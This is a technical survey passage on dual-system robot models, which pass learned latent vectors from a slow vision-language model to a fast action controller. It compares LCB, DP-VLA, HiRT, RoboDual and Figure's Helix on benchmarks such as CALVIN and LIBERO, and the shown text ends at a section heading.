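# Learned latent vectors passed between reasoning and control systems in dual-system robot models

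## Robots that pair a slow reasoning model with a fast controller

A dual-system robot model controls a robot with two neural networks. The larger network, or slow system, is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and is trained mostly on data from the internet. It processes a camera image and a person's instruction, usually about ten times a second or less. The smaller network, or fast system, turns the result into tens or hundreds of movement commands a second. The pair is a type of vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions.

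The slow system has to send the fast one some kind of message, such as a sentence. In many recent designs, including Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the message is a latent, which is one or more lists of numbers. The networks learn how to use these numbers during training, and a person cannot read their meaning.

### The difference in speed

Google's RT-2, an early vision-language-action model (VLA), produces robot actions piece by piece, as a chatbot produces text. *A Dual Process VLA* (Han, Kim and Jang, 2024) reports that RT-2's 55-billion-parameter version runs at 1 to 3 Hz (times per second) and its 5-billion-parameter version at about 5 Hz. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reaches 6 Hz. Small controllers without a large language model run at around 50 Hz, but they do worse in surroundings that their training data did not cover. Controllers for industrial arms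 need input at 500 Hz or above, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026).

Running the large network at such rates would also waste most of its computation. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene (which objects are present, roughly where they are, and what the task requires) changes about once a second. The robot must correct for contact, drift and small object movements at 20 to 50 Hz.

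Delay reduces performance when something in the scene is moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added controlled delays to several VLAs in simulation. With the target moving at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lets it travel one centimetre. This delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Precise tasks suffer because the target has moved since the camera saw it, and tasks that need continuous motion suffer if the robot stops while the network computes.

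The size of the gap depends on hardware and software, though. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. With carefully tuned software on one consumer graphics card, it has been measured completing a run in 20 milliseconds with one camera and 37 with three. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) compares these measurements with its own theoretical limits. It calls 10 Hz acceptable and 100 Hz high performance, so a single network of this size already meets the lower standard. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) likewise reports π0 keeping up with 30 camera frames a second, and suggests adding another VLM above it, at 1 to 10 Hz, for scene perception and planning. Speed alone therefore does not require separate reasoning and control systems at 3 billion parameters. The case for separating them is stronger with larger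 VLMs and with the weaker computers that a robot can carry.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A VLM works on tokens. In language models a token is a word or part of one, but Black and colleagues use the term for any slot in the input or output sequence, whether it holds a piece of text, an image patch or a robot action. A typical π0 set-up turns each camera image into 256 tokens, so three cameras and a 32-token instruction make a sequence of 800.

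The network first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Each layer then recalculates these lists in turn. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. It has 2,048 numbers in π0's language model and 4,096 in OpenVLA.

Tokens exchange information through attention. From each hidden state the layer computes three vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The token with query *q* then receives a weighted sum of the values of the tokens it can draw on:

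output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with weights w = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In cross-attention, the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another. Many fast systems use cross-attention to get information from the slow system's hidden states.

### How the fast system produces movement

Most of these models learn by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and commands. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image is close to the recorded command.

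The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from a single run of the network; π0 produces 50 actions at a time. Chunks let a slow network move the robot smoothly, because a network that runs five times a second and outputs ten actions each time supplies 50 commands a second. But they don't make the robot react any sooner, because when it carries out the tenth action, the image that action is based on is already 180 milliseconds old, plus the time the computation took.

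Recorded demonstrations also disagree with each other. Suppose half the operators reached round a bottle on the left and half on the right: a network that learns the average of the recordings will reach straight into the bottle. Flow matching avoids this by turning random noise into a chunk in several small steps, so that different noise can end in different complete movements. Let *A* be a recorded chunk, *ε* random noise of the same shape and *τ* a number between 0 and 1. Mix the two:

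A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network *v* receives this mixture, *τ* and a context *c*, which in a dual-system model consists of the latent and the current observation. Training minimises

L = E ‖ v(A_τ, τ, c) − (A − ε) ‖²

where E is the average over recordings, noise and values of *τ*. The target, *A* − *ε*, is the straight direction from the noise to the recorded chunk. This is the simplest version of the loss in the general treatment by Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, with a context added. To produce a new chunk, the computer draws fresh noise at *τ* = 0 and moves along the predicted direction, in π0's case with ten steps of 0.1 each. (Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own stepping rule.) Diffusion, an older relative, also goes from noise to data in steps; it defines the path between them through a random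 process that gradually adds noise to the data. Some fast systems use neither and predict the action directly.

### The latent

With these terms the interface takes two lines. Let *f* be the slow system and *g* the fast one:

z = f(image, instruction)

action = g(z, current observation)

Han and colleagues write their model in this form. The current observation can include several camera views and the robot's joint angles. If *z* comes from an image older than that observation, as it may, it is a stale latent.

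Designers don't choose what each number in *z* represents. When training adjusts both networks, it compares only the final action with the recorded one, so *f* and *g* can use any code that works for both, and a second training run may produce a different code. Some designers freeze the VLM, in which case *z* is a hidden state it already learned to produce, and only *g* adapts.

Other messages could fill the same place between the two networks:

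- A text subgoal is a short phrase such as "pick up the cup", which a person can read and correct.
- A drawn trajectory or keypoint marks positions in the image or in space, so anyone can lay it over the camera picture and see where the robot should go.
- Program code calls functions that a programmer has named and defined.
- A coarse action is a rough movement in the robot's own units, which an engineer can measure.

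*Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hierarchical models from dual-system models by whether they produce an interpretable intermediate output, such as subtasks, keypoints or programs. Hierarchical models do, while dual-system models don't. Not every paper follows this distinction. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) uses the name "dual-system" for two networks that exchange only actions and can each control the robot alone. It argues for this design because a fast system that depends on the slow one's internal features is harder to upgrade separately.

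Researchers also disagree about which models count as dual-system. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts a model only if its fast system receives its own fresh perception, such as camera images. That test excludes π0 and GR00T N1, although Shao and colleagues list GR00T N1 as dual-system. The stricter definition makes sense for a study of reaction speed, but the wider one is more helpful for studying what passes between the networks, because the message in GR00T N1 is just as unreadable as in models that meet the stricter one. The two systems also don't have to be separate networks. *UniFS* (2026) contrasts GR00T N1, which keeps the VLM and the action network as separate modules, with Fast-in-Slow, whose fast system is inside the VLM.

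### One instruction, from camera to joints

In an illustrative example with round numbers, a robot arm with seven joints and a gripper receives the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Its slow system completes five runs a second.

A camera above the counter takes a picture. The slow system converts the picture and the sentence into tokens and passes them through its layers once, without writing a plan. The hidden state of the last token, a vector of, say, 4,096 numbers, becomes *z*.

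The fast system takes *z*, an image from a wrist camera, and the seven joint angles as input. It starts with a table of random numbers that has ten rows, one for each 20-millisecond interval, and eight columns, one for each joint and one for the gripper. Ten flow-matching steps turn the table into commands. The first row might turn the shoulder by half a degree and keep the gripper open. After the robot carries out two rows, which takes 40 milliseconds, the fast system runs again with a new wrist image and the same *z*. It does this about five times before a new *z* arrives.

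If somebody nudges the cup, the next wrist-camera image shows the change within 40 milliseconds, and the fast system can correct its reach while *z* still derives from the old scene. When the gripper closes on the cup, *z* will change too if the slow system keeps running, though nobody has labelled any part of it "cup in hand, go to the sink". In Han and colleagues' model, *z* does not change because the slow system runs only once per instruction, so the fast system has to infer from its own cameras how far the task has progressed.

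How much information *z* must carry depends on the kitchen. If there is one cup and one sink, and every training recording in that kitchen showed the same task, the fast system could succeed with a blank *z*. If there are three cups on the counter and the user asks for the red one, *z* has to specify which cup, because this fast system never receives the user's request.

### System 1 and System 2

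Many papers call the fast controller System 1 and the slow reasoning model System 2. The terms come from dual-process theory in psychology, which Daniel Kahneman popularized in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. Cui and colleagues credit Han and colleagues with bringing the theory into this field through their model DP-VLA, and credit an earlier model, LCB, with the two-network structure.

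The analogy describes the systems' speeds well but often misleads about reasoning. DP-VLA's slow system processes the first image and the instruction and outputs only a hidden state from that computation, without drawing a series of intermediate conclusions. A hard instruction passes through the same number of layers as an easy one of the same length. Yang and colleagues train their slow system to write a short chain of reasoning, but the robot does not need that text in operation, and the fast system uses identical features with or without it.

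Another difference is that human System 2 can override an intuitive response. In the two-line scheme above, the slow system provides *z* as an input to every action but has no separate way to stop one.

Some models do reason at length before acting. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a vision-language model whose success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, depends heavily on its reasoning effort. Its success rate is 74.4% at the highest reported setting and 21.9% at the low one. π0 writes no reasoning and averages 94.1% on the same benchmark, according to the comparison in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026). So reasoning at length can matter a great deal to a model that uses it, but the tasks on which researchers usually test dual-system models do not require it.

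### CALVIN and LIBERO

Much of the evidence on these models comes from two simulated benchmarks. One is *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), which has four versions of a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a button, a light switch and three coloured blocks. A seven-joint arm faces the desk and receives commands at 30 Hz. The training data are 24 hours of free play by three untrained people, with language labels on only 1% of it. The simulator checks 34 tasks by fixed rules. For example, a drawer counts as open once it has moved at least 10 centimetres.

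The main test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions each, and a chain ends at the first failure. The usual score is the average number of tasks completed per chain, from 0 to 5. It equals the sum of the shares of chains with at least one, two, three, four and five tasks completed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports shares of 100%, 98.3%, 96.0%, 92.6% and 88.1%, for a score of 4.75. That result is for the hardest setting, ABC→D, in which the model trains on three desks and is tested on the fourth, which it has not seen. The original baseline never completed four tasks in a row in this setting. Papers do not always run the same number of chains. Cui and colleagues ran many of their comparisons on only the first 100, too few to settle small differences.

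Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed their 130 tasks for a different purpose, to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Most VLA papers ignore the original measures and report plain success rates on four suites of ten tasks:

| Suite | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|
| Spatial | where the right one of two identical bowls stands |
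| Object | which object the robot must pick up |
| Goal | only the goal; objects and layout stay the same |
| Long | longer tasks that mix these kinds of knowledge |

An attempt succeeds if every goal condition, such as "the bowl is on the plate", is true in the simulator. A model commonly gets 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite, and its overall score is the mean of the four suites' success rates. *RoboSeed* (2026) lists a model with 487 successes out of 500 on Spatial and a mean of 96.75%. The Goal suite is the most useful for studying latents because all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the model can identify the task only from the instruction. In the other suites, it may be able to infer the task from the scene.

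Scores on standard LIBERO are already close to the maximum; *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* reports a mean of 98.15% for one of its own models. These scores are weaker evidence of ability than they seem, because the test tasks are the training tasks with slightly shifted objects, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced an instruction about a bottle of salad dressing with "xxx", the model still fetched the salad dressing. When they moved objects further, success mostly fell to zero, although π0.5, a successor of π0, kept 38% on the Goal suite. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) offers 10,030 tasks altered in seven kinds of ways, and scores drop less there. The model in *RoboSeed* fell from 96.75% to 80.03% without further training. The objects don't move on their own in either variant. As Wen and colleagues note, a slow network in a static scene mainly takes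 longer to finish, so standard LIBERO is a poor test of the quick reactions that engineers added the fast system to provide.

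## The first learned bridges: LCB, DP-VLA, HiRT and RoboDual

Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB) is the earliest of four models that set the pattern for dual-system robots. Shentu, Wu and colleagues presented it in May 2024, in *From LLMs to Actions*, and designed it to replace the sentences that a language model would otherwise write for a robot's controller. DP-VLA, HiRT and RoboDual followed later that year. All four pair a vision-language model (VLM) of about 7 billion parameters with a much smaller fast system. They differ mainly in which values they pass from the VLM and how the fast system incorporates them.

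### The case against sentences

Shentu and colleagues give two reasons to avoid language as the interface. The first is that some behaviour is hard to break down into steps described in words. Their example is a dance routine. A sentence can name the dance, but describing the timing and shape of each movement would take pages.

The other reason concerns training. Words are discrete, so a small change to the VLM's weights usually leaves the written command unchanged, and the error in the robot's movement then doesn't show how to adjust those weights. An engineer can instead train the VLM directly to write the right commands, but robot commands are narrow and repetitive, and a network trained on them can lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). A latent consists of continuous numbers, so the movement error can pass back through it into the VLM. If a new token carries the latent, the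 VLM's existing words can also keep their meanings.

LCB's experiments are relevant only to the argument about training. Its two benchmarks use tasks such as pushing blocks and opening drawers, which a short sentence can fully describe, so they can't show whether a latent could convey a movement that is hard to describe in words, like a dance.

### The ACT token

The mechanism comes from image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. In *LISA*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted a VLM to segment objects from indirect descriptions such as "the food with high Vitamin C". VLMs output text, so an earlier system, VisionLLM, wrote the object's outline as a list of polygon corners, but it took far more computing to train than LISA.

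Lai and colleagues instead added a SEG token to the VLM's vocabulary. When the VLM produces this token, the token's hidden state from the last layer passes through a small network to a separate decoder, which combines it with image features to draw the mask. Training minimizes the sum of a text loss and a mask loss, so errors in the mask also adjust the VLM.

LISA's training data contained no indirect descriptions, yet its 7-billion-parameter version scored 44.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct masks. The best earlier system compared scored 28.5. Further training on 239 examples raised LISA's score to 52.9. A single vector can evidently give a decoder with no language ability of its own enough information to identify the object that answers a question.

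LCB does the same for movement, with an ACT token in place of the SEG token. Its slow system is LLaVA, an open VLM, and its fast system is a controller already trained to follow written instructions. For example, a user might ask the robot to move the block nearest the bottom right corner to a block of similar colour.

1. LLaVA processes the camera image and the request. It writes a short reply, for instance that it will move the blue cube to the blue moon, and ends with the ACT token.
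2. The software takes *h*, the hidden state of the ACT token at the last layer. This token can draw on every earlier token through attention, so *h* can combine information from the image, the request and the reply.
3. A linear projection, z = Wh + b, converts *h* to the length that the controller expects. Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. When Cui and colleagues rebuilt the design, their projection went from 4,096 numbers to 512.
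4. The controller receives *z* where it used to receive the embedding of a sentence. It combines *z* with its own current observation and outputs actions.

The model uses the last-layer hidden state of an ordinary word to predict the next word. The ACT token ends the reply, so its hidden state is barely needed for prediction and can be trained for another purpose.

To teach LLaVA this format, Shentu and colleagues turned robot recordings into short conversations that end in the ACT token. Some requests refer to the target only indirectly, and the reply identifies the object the user means. For tasks with several steps, the data also indicate whether the robot is starting, continuing, moving on to the next step or stopping, and LLaVA receives the previous action as context.

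### The three-part loss

LCB's training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁ L_policy(π, oₜ, aₜ, z) + λ₂ L_LM(f, x_text, x_image) + λ₃ L_CLIP(z, g_text)

Here π is the controller, *oₜ* the current observation, *aₜ* the recorded action and *f* the VLM. The VLM's inputs are *x_text* and *x_image*, and *g_text* is a plain description of the immediate goal. The three λs are the weights on the terms.

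The policy loss measures how far the controller's output is from the recorded action. It is the only term that depends on whether *z* produces the right movement, and it can adjust both networks. The language-modelling loss is ordinary next-word prediction on the replies, which helps LLaVA keep its ability to write and teaches it when to produce the ACT token.

The CLIP loss pulls *z* towards the embedding of *g_text*. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and many robot controllers use its text network to encode instructions. A controller that has only received sentence embeddings would treat an arbitrary vector as noise, so the loss keeps *z* close to the inputs that the controller already handles. *From LLMs to Actions* reports that this term was necessary.

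Training also proceeds in stages for the same reason. At first the controller stays frozen while LLaVA learns to produce latents that suit it. LLaVA itself is trained only through LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

The CLIP loss conflicts with the dance argument, though. If a sentence cannot describe a movement, a latent trained to be close to that sentence's embedding will probably describe it poorly too. Cui and colleagues object that the loss limits the model to cases the controller has already learned, and they left it out of their own model after re-testing LCB's choices.

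### LCB's results

In the Language Table simulation, a robot pushes coloured blocks around a tabletop. LCB averaged 80% success on its standard tasks, against 77% for the original controller. It did better on four of the five task types and worse on the fifth, moving a block to a position relative to another block (66% against 70%). Both models learned from the same recordings, but LCB also has a 7-billion-parameter VLM. *From LLMs to Actions* attributes the gain partly to this extra capacity, so the three-point difference does not measure the benefit of passing a latent instead of a sentence.

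A better test of that comes from two harder sets of tasks on the same table. In one, the robot has to work out which block is closest to a corner and push it to another of the same shape or colour. In the other, it has to sort blocks into a corner over many steps. Shentu and colleagues compared LCB with three systems that sent the original controller written commands:

- LLaVA without further training, with a few examples in its prompt
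- GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, with examples and with markers drawn on the objects in the image
- LLaVA after fine-tuning on the exact commands that the controller expects

LCB did better than the systems that relied on prompting. On the reasoning tasks, the fine-tuned LLaVA matched a controller that received the correct command directly, and LCB did as well or slightly better. So written commands lose little on tasks of this kind once the language model has learned the controller's vocabulary. LCB had a clearer lead on sorting.

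The fine-tuned LLaVA could no longer hold a conversation and wrote only commands, a loss that success rates don't measure. LCB could still explain its reasoning in words alongside the latent. This supports the argument about forgetting, although the evidence is only sample outputs, which don't measure how much ability either model lost. Mixing ordinary conversations into the text model's training might have protected it too.

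The CALVIN experiment tested whether LCB could follow instructions in unfamiliar words. Its fast system in this experiment was 3D Diffuser Actor, a diffusion controller that uses a three-dimensional representation of the scene and receives instructions as CLIP embeddings. The models trained on the original instructions and were tested, in the ABC→D setting, on versions that GPT-4 had reworded. LCB completed an average of 1.78 tasks per chain, compared with 1.42 for the controller alone. LCB finished the first task in 73.6% of chains and all five in 9.9%, while the controller alone did so in 65.2% and 6.1%.

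The same table lists an average of 0.40 for RoboFlamingo, a VLA that runs its large model at every step. This must be an error, because its five shares (62.0%, 33.0%, 16.4%, 8.6% and 4.6%) add up to about 1.25. LCB's lead over RoboFlamingo is therefore about half a task per chain, less than half the lead suggested by the printed average.

LCB improves modestly on the controller alone. Cui and colleagues report that 3D Diffuser Actor scores 3.27 with the original wording, so rewording the instructions lowers its score by 1.85 tasks per chain. LCB recovers 0.36 of that, or about a fifth. The comparison does not include a model that translates each reworded instruction back into the original phrasing and passes it on as text. The CALVIN results therefore show that a VLM helps with unfamiliar wording, but not whether the latent delivers that help better than text would.

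### DP-VLA and the frozen feature

Han and colleagues use OpenVLA, which can produce robot actions itself, as the slow system in DP-VLA. They pass one of its hidden states, a vector of 4,096 numbers, to the fast system and use no special token. In their best model, OpenVLA stays frozen and only the fast system learns. This makes it easy to swap in a newer VLM, although the fast system would need retraining to use the new model's hidden states.

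The fast system in DP-VLA is BC-Transformer, a small controller that normally receives its instruction as a CLIP embedding. DP-VLA replaces that embedding with OpenVLA's hidden state, passed through a small network. The controller also receives three camera views and the arm's position, while OpenVLA processes one image, taken when the instruction arrives.

Han and colleagues tested DP-VLA on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with kitchen styles and objects absent from the training data. DP-VLA succeeded in 57.3% of attempts and BC-Transformer alone in 47.6%. Over the first 50 frames of an attempt, DP-VLA averaged 0.030 seconds per step, BC-Transformer 0.022 and OpenVLA 0.253.

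OpenVLA on its own succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts after fine-tuning on the same kitchen recordings, even though it predicted more than 97% of the recorded action tokens correctly in training. Because it is a weak baseline here, the comparison with BC-Transformer is a better measure of what the latent adds. DP-VLA did better than BC-Transformer on 16 tasks, worse on seven and equally well on one. Some of the largest gains were on double doors, where success rose from 48% to 80% for opening and from 46% to 84% for closing. Han and colleagues think that BC-Transformer has trouble telling instructions about single and double doors apart, which a better representation of the sentence would help with. But success at opening a single door fell from 50% to 42%.

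They also compared hidden states from four places in the fine-tuned OpenVLA:

| Source of the latent | Success |
|---|---|
| Average over the instruction's tokens | 53.3% |
| Last token of the instruction | 49.0% |
| Start of the action output | 54.3% |
| End of the action output | 52.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that hidden states from the action output hold more information about movement, but their results support this only weakly. A plain average of the hidden states over the instruction scores within one point of the best result and higher than hidden states from the end of the action output. Success rates on single tasks come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 attempts per task, or 1,200 in all, so a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

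A separate comparison used the last token of the instruction and found that the original OpenVLA produced better latents than the version fine-tuned on kitchen data (55.6% against 51.2%). The likely reason is forgetting, which LCB was also designed to avoid. Freezing the VLM is a simpler way to avoid forgetting than adding a new token, but a frozen VLM cannot learn what the fast system needs.

### HiRT and the pooled feature

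A single token may miss information that other tokens hold. *HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the last-layer hidden states of all tokens in its slow system, the VLM InstructBLIP. A trainable attention block condenses them into one latent, in effect a weighted average. (Cui and colleagues' comparison table lists this step as max pooling, which would keep the largest value in each position.) Training uses the error in the final action to adjust the VLM through LoRA and to update all the weights of the fast system.

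The fast system has 35 million parameters in simulation and 150 million on the real robot. Its inputs are recent camera images and the latest latent, which can enter in three ways. FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, uses *z* to rescale and shift the features *H* that the network computes from an image:

H′ = (W_γ z) · H + W_β z

The matrices W_γ and W_β are learned. If the instruction concerns a drawer, for example, FiLM could strengthen features that respond to handles. The second route is cross-attention, where the image tokens attend to *z*. If pooling leaves one vector, as HiRT's notation suggests, the softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query, so attention has no other vectors to select from and every image token receives the same addition. The third route adds *z* as an extra token in the last stage, where the network combines all tokens into an action.

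Using FiLM as the only route lowered the model's success rate. In a simulated kitchen, the rate fell from 80.8% with the full model to 64.2%. In recoloured versions of the kitchen, it fell from 76.0% to 61.5%.

HiRT ran at 9.8 Hz, while a single-network VLA that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison ran at 4.1 Hz. Their success rates on ordinary real-world tasks were about the same (70.0% and 71.3%, respectively). When the target moved across the table at one centimetre a second, HiRT succeeded in 75% of attempts and the single network in 48%.

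Update rate alone cannot explain that gap. RT-1, a small controller without a large VLM, ran at 20.1 Hz and succeeded in only 18% of the same attempts. The target also moves just 2.4 millimetres during one cycle of the 4.1-Hz model. Total time probably matters too, since the single network took 9.25 seconds to complete a similar task with a stationary object, while HiRT took 6.18 seconds. The tests were small, with 20 attempts per task.

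Zhang and colleagues also trained the fast system on latents computed from randomly chosen earlier images, to prepare it for latents that arrive late. LCB and DP-VLA did not do this.

### RoboDual and the mixed message

RoboDual passes the most information of the four. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Synergistic, Generalized and Efficient Dual-System for Robotic Manipulation*, start from OpenVLA, which they call the generalist, and add a fast "specialist" with 20 million trainable parameters. The specialist receives three things from the generalist:

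- task latents, the hidden states that represent the instruction
- action latents, the hidden states from which OpenVLA produces its actions
- the actions themselves, each rounded to one of 256 values

The rounded actions are readable, unlike the latents.

The specialist is a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model that uses attention in every layer. A linear projection converts the latents to its format, and they serve as keys and values for cross-attention, along with features from the specialist's own sensors. Because there are several latent vectors, each action in the chunk can draw on different ones. The rounded actions are instead paired with the noisy actions for the same moments, giving the specialist a rough draft to refine. The specialist can also use depth images, touch sensors and a gripper camera, none of which OpenVLA takes as input.

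Bu and colleagues use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the latents' influence. They drop the latents and the robot's own joint readings from a tenth of the training examples, so the specialist also learns to act without them. When running the robot, the specialist predicts an action with and without this information and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

RoboDual trains its two networks separately. The generalist first learns to predict action tokens on the target robot, and the specialist then learns to use its outputs. On CALVIN, the generalist stopped improving at 3.27 after about 1,400 GPU-hours. One hour of specialist training on eight GPUs raised the score to 3.52, and the final score was 3.66. With reworded instructions, RoboDual still reached 3.47, almost twice LCB's 1.78 (the same table repeats the faulty 0.40 for RoboFlamingo). The interface is only one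 possible reason for this lead. Pretraining is another, since RoboDual's generalist started from OpenVLA, which had already trained on a large collection of robot recordings with varied instructions, whereas LCB started from LLaVA, which had trained on images and text.

On a real robot, RoboDual produced 15 actions a second and OpenVLA produced 3.9. RoboDual's specialist runs eight times for each run of the generalist. Eight specialist runs at 0.035 seconds each take 0.28 seconds and one OpenVLA run takes about 0.26, so eight actions take about 0.54 seconds. The reported 15 a second is therefore what the two networks would reach if they ran one after the other. Across tests with moved objects, distractions, new backgrounds and new objects, RoboDual succeeded in 70.0% of attempts and OpenVLA in 41.7%.

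The rounded actions, which are the readable part of the message, may have contributed more than the latents. Bu and colleagues credit the rounded actions with an improvement of 0.8, while removing the task latents alone lowered performance by 0.14 tasks per chain, but the comparison holds only if both figures are on the same scale. The second figure also probably understates the latents' contribution, because the action latents remained and may hold much of the same information about the task. Bu and colleagues list failure to follow the instruction among the main causes of failure on the real robot, and suspect that the specialist does not make full use of the generalist's understanding of language.

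### What later models kept

| Model | Training of the slow system | What it passes | How the fast system takes it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | LoRA, partly on the action error | Hidden state of one ACT token | In place of a sentence embedding |
| DP-VLA | Frozen in the best version | One existing hidden state | In place of a sentence embedding |
| HiRT | LoRA, on the action error | Pooled hidden states of the last layer | FiLM, cross-attention and an extra token |
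| RoboDual | LoRA, separately from the fast system | Task latents, action latents and rounded actions | Cross-attention; actions enter as a draft |

All four systems are now out of date as robot controllers, but their methods of connecting the networks have lasted better. RoboDual's 3.66 on CALVIN was a leading score in 2024, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 reached 4.75 in 2026.

OpenHelix, a 2025 model by Cui and colleagues, keeps LCB's ACT token, linear projection and pair of networks. On the slow side, it freezes LLaVA completely and trains only the new token's embedding. DP-VLA's use of existing hidden states from a frozen VLM continues in GR00T N1, which takes them from the middle of the VLM, whereas all four early models read the latent from the end. The middle states may hold more visual information and take less time to compute. Some slow systems have also become smaller, such as that of the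 2025 model DexVLA, which uses a VLM with 2 billion parameters.

RoboDual's fast system looks the most modern of the four. In 2025, Cui and colleagues described diffusion transformers and flow matching as the general consensus for fast systems. The action-only interface of *Fast and Accurate* is a successor to RoboDual's rounded actions.

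## Figure's Helix and its single latent vector

In February 2025 the American company Figure applied the two-network pattern to a humanoid robot. Its announcement, *Helix*, describes a VLA that moves the wrists, fingers, torso and head together and runs entirely on the robot's onboard computers. As in LCB and HiRT, the slow system condenses its result into one latent vector, and both networks are trained on the error in the robot's movement.

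### From the command to the joints

Figure calls the slow system S2, short for System 2. It is an open-weight VLM with 7 billion parameters that takes in an image from the robot's camera, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language. Seven to nine times a second, S2 condenses these inputs into a single vector of continuous numbers. Figure writes that the vector contains "all semantic task-relevant information", but reports no measurement of this, so the phrase is best read as a design goal.

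The fast system, S1, is a transformer with 80 million parameters that runs 200 times a second, so it uses each vector for about 22 to 29 steps before the next one arrives. S1 receives the same kinds of images and body measurements as S2, but more often. Figure lists no language input for S1, so the vector is its only source of information about the person's request.

A convolutional network inside S1 turns the camera image into a list of visual features. S1 projects S2's latent vector to the length of its own tokens and appends the result to that list. When a later part of S1 attends to the list, it divides its attention weight between the latent and the visual features. With 99 visual features and equal attention scores, the latent would get 1% of the weight, so training has to raise its score whenever the command matters. In HiRT, cross-attention has only a single pooled vector to attend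 to, so that vector's weight is always 1. Helix can give the latent a large weight while it chooses an object and almost none while it closes a finger. It could also learn to give the latent too little weight, and Figure has not published attention weights that would show how much S1 uses it.

S1 controls 35 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, including the pose of each wrist, the bending and spreading of the fingers, and the direction of the torso and head.

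Figure also added an artificial action, "percentage task completion", which S1 predicts along with the movements. It lets Helix estimate when it has finished, which makes it easier to run several behaviours in a row. For example, a program could send the next command once the number approaches 100. Unlike the latent, this number has a fixed meaning, so a person can follow it while the robot works. But it only estimates progress, and it might still rise steadily when the robot has picked the wrong object.

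### Labels, loss and gradients

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of remote-controlled movement from several robots and operators, which it says is less than 5% of the size of earlier VLA datasets. The recordings did not come with commands, so Figure afterwards gave a VLM short clips from the robots' cameras and asked it what instruction would have produced the action in each.

Training uses a standard regression loss. Figure does not give the formula, but squared error is a common choice:

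L = ‖ g(z, o) − a* ‖², with z = f(o′, command)

Here *f* is S2, *g* is S1, *a\** is the recorded action, and *o* and *o′* are the observations that S1 and S2 receive. To work out how to change S2's weights θ, the computer applies the chain rule, with *a* as S1's output:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂z · ∂z/∂θ

The first factor is the direction of the action's error. The second is how the action would change if the vector changed, and the third is how S2's weights affect the vector. Through this product, an error in a finger's position can change the VLM's weights. But if S1's actions barely depend on the vector, the second factor is close to zero and S2 learns almost nothing from the error.

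Figure describes only this loss. Helix has no counterpart to LCB's CLIP loss, so nothing in its training favours a vector that resembles a description of the task.

Plain regression, unlike flow matching, averages over demonstrations that disagree. The labels may reduce this problem, because the labelling VLM generated them from recordings of what the operator did. If a label mentions the left hand, S2 can pass that information to S1, which then no longer has to average over both hands. Figure does not say how detailed its labels are.

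### The hand-over between two GPUs

Each robot has two low-power GPUs, one for each system. S2 runs in the background on the first. After each run, it overwrites the vector in shared memory and starts again with the latest image and command. S1 runs on the second GPU and reads the vector currently in shared memory, together with a fresh observation.

Neither system waits for the other, so a slow run of the VLM does not interrupt the movement. The vector is therefore always somewhat out of date, and Figure prepares S1 for this by training it on data with a matching time offset. Figure does not describe a way for S1 to detect that S2 has stopped updating the vector.

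### Figure's reasons for the design

Figure presents Helix as a way around the usual trade-off between a VLM's breadth and a small controller's speed. It says Helix runs as fast as the company's best single-task controllers and can still handle thousands of unfamiliar objects.

Another reason is the number of joints. Earlier VLAs such as RT-2 output actions as tokens, which Figure considers workable for an arm with a simple gripper but hard to scale to a humanoid. Controlling 35 degrees of freedom at 200 Hz takes 7,000 numbers a second. A VLM that output one token per number could not keep up, although compression would shorten the sequence.

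Figure also values simplicity, since both networks are of standard types, and the freedom to improve the two systems separately. Joint training limits that freedom, because replacing the VLM would require retraining S1. *Fast and Accurate* objects to this kind of dependence. S1's sensors and the joints it controls are easier to change, because S2 does not have to process either.

These arguments support using two systems or continuous actions, but they don't explain why the systems should communicate through a vector instead of a sentence. Having S2 generate a short sentence several times a second might be too slow on the robot's hardware, and it would block the gradient between the systems, but Figure doesn't make either argument explicitly.

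### What the first demonstrations show about the vector

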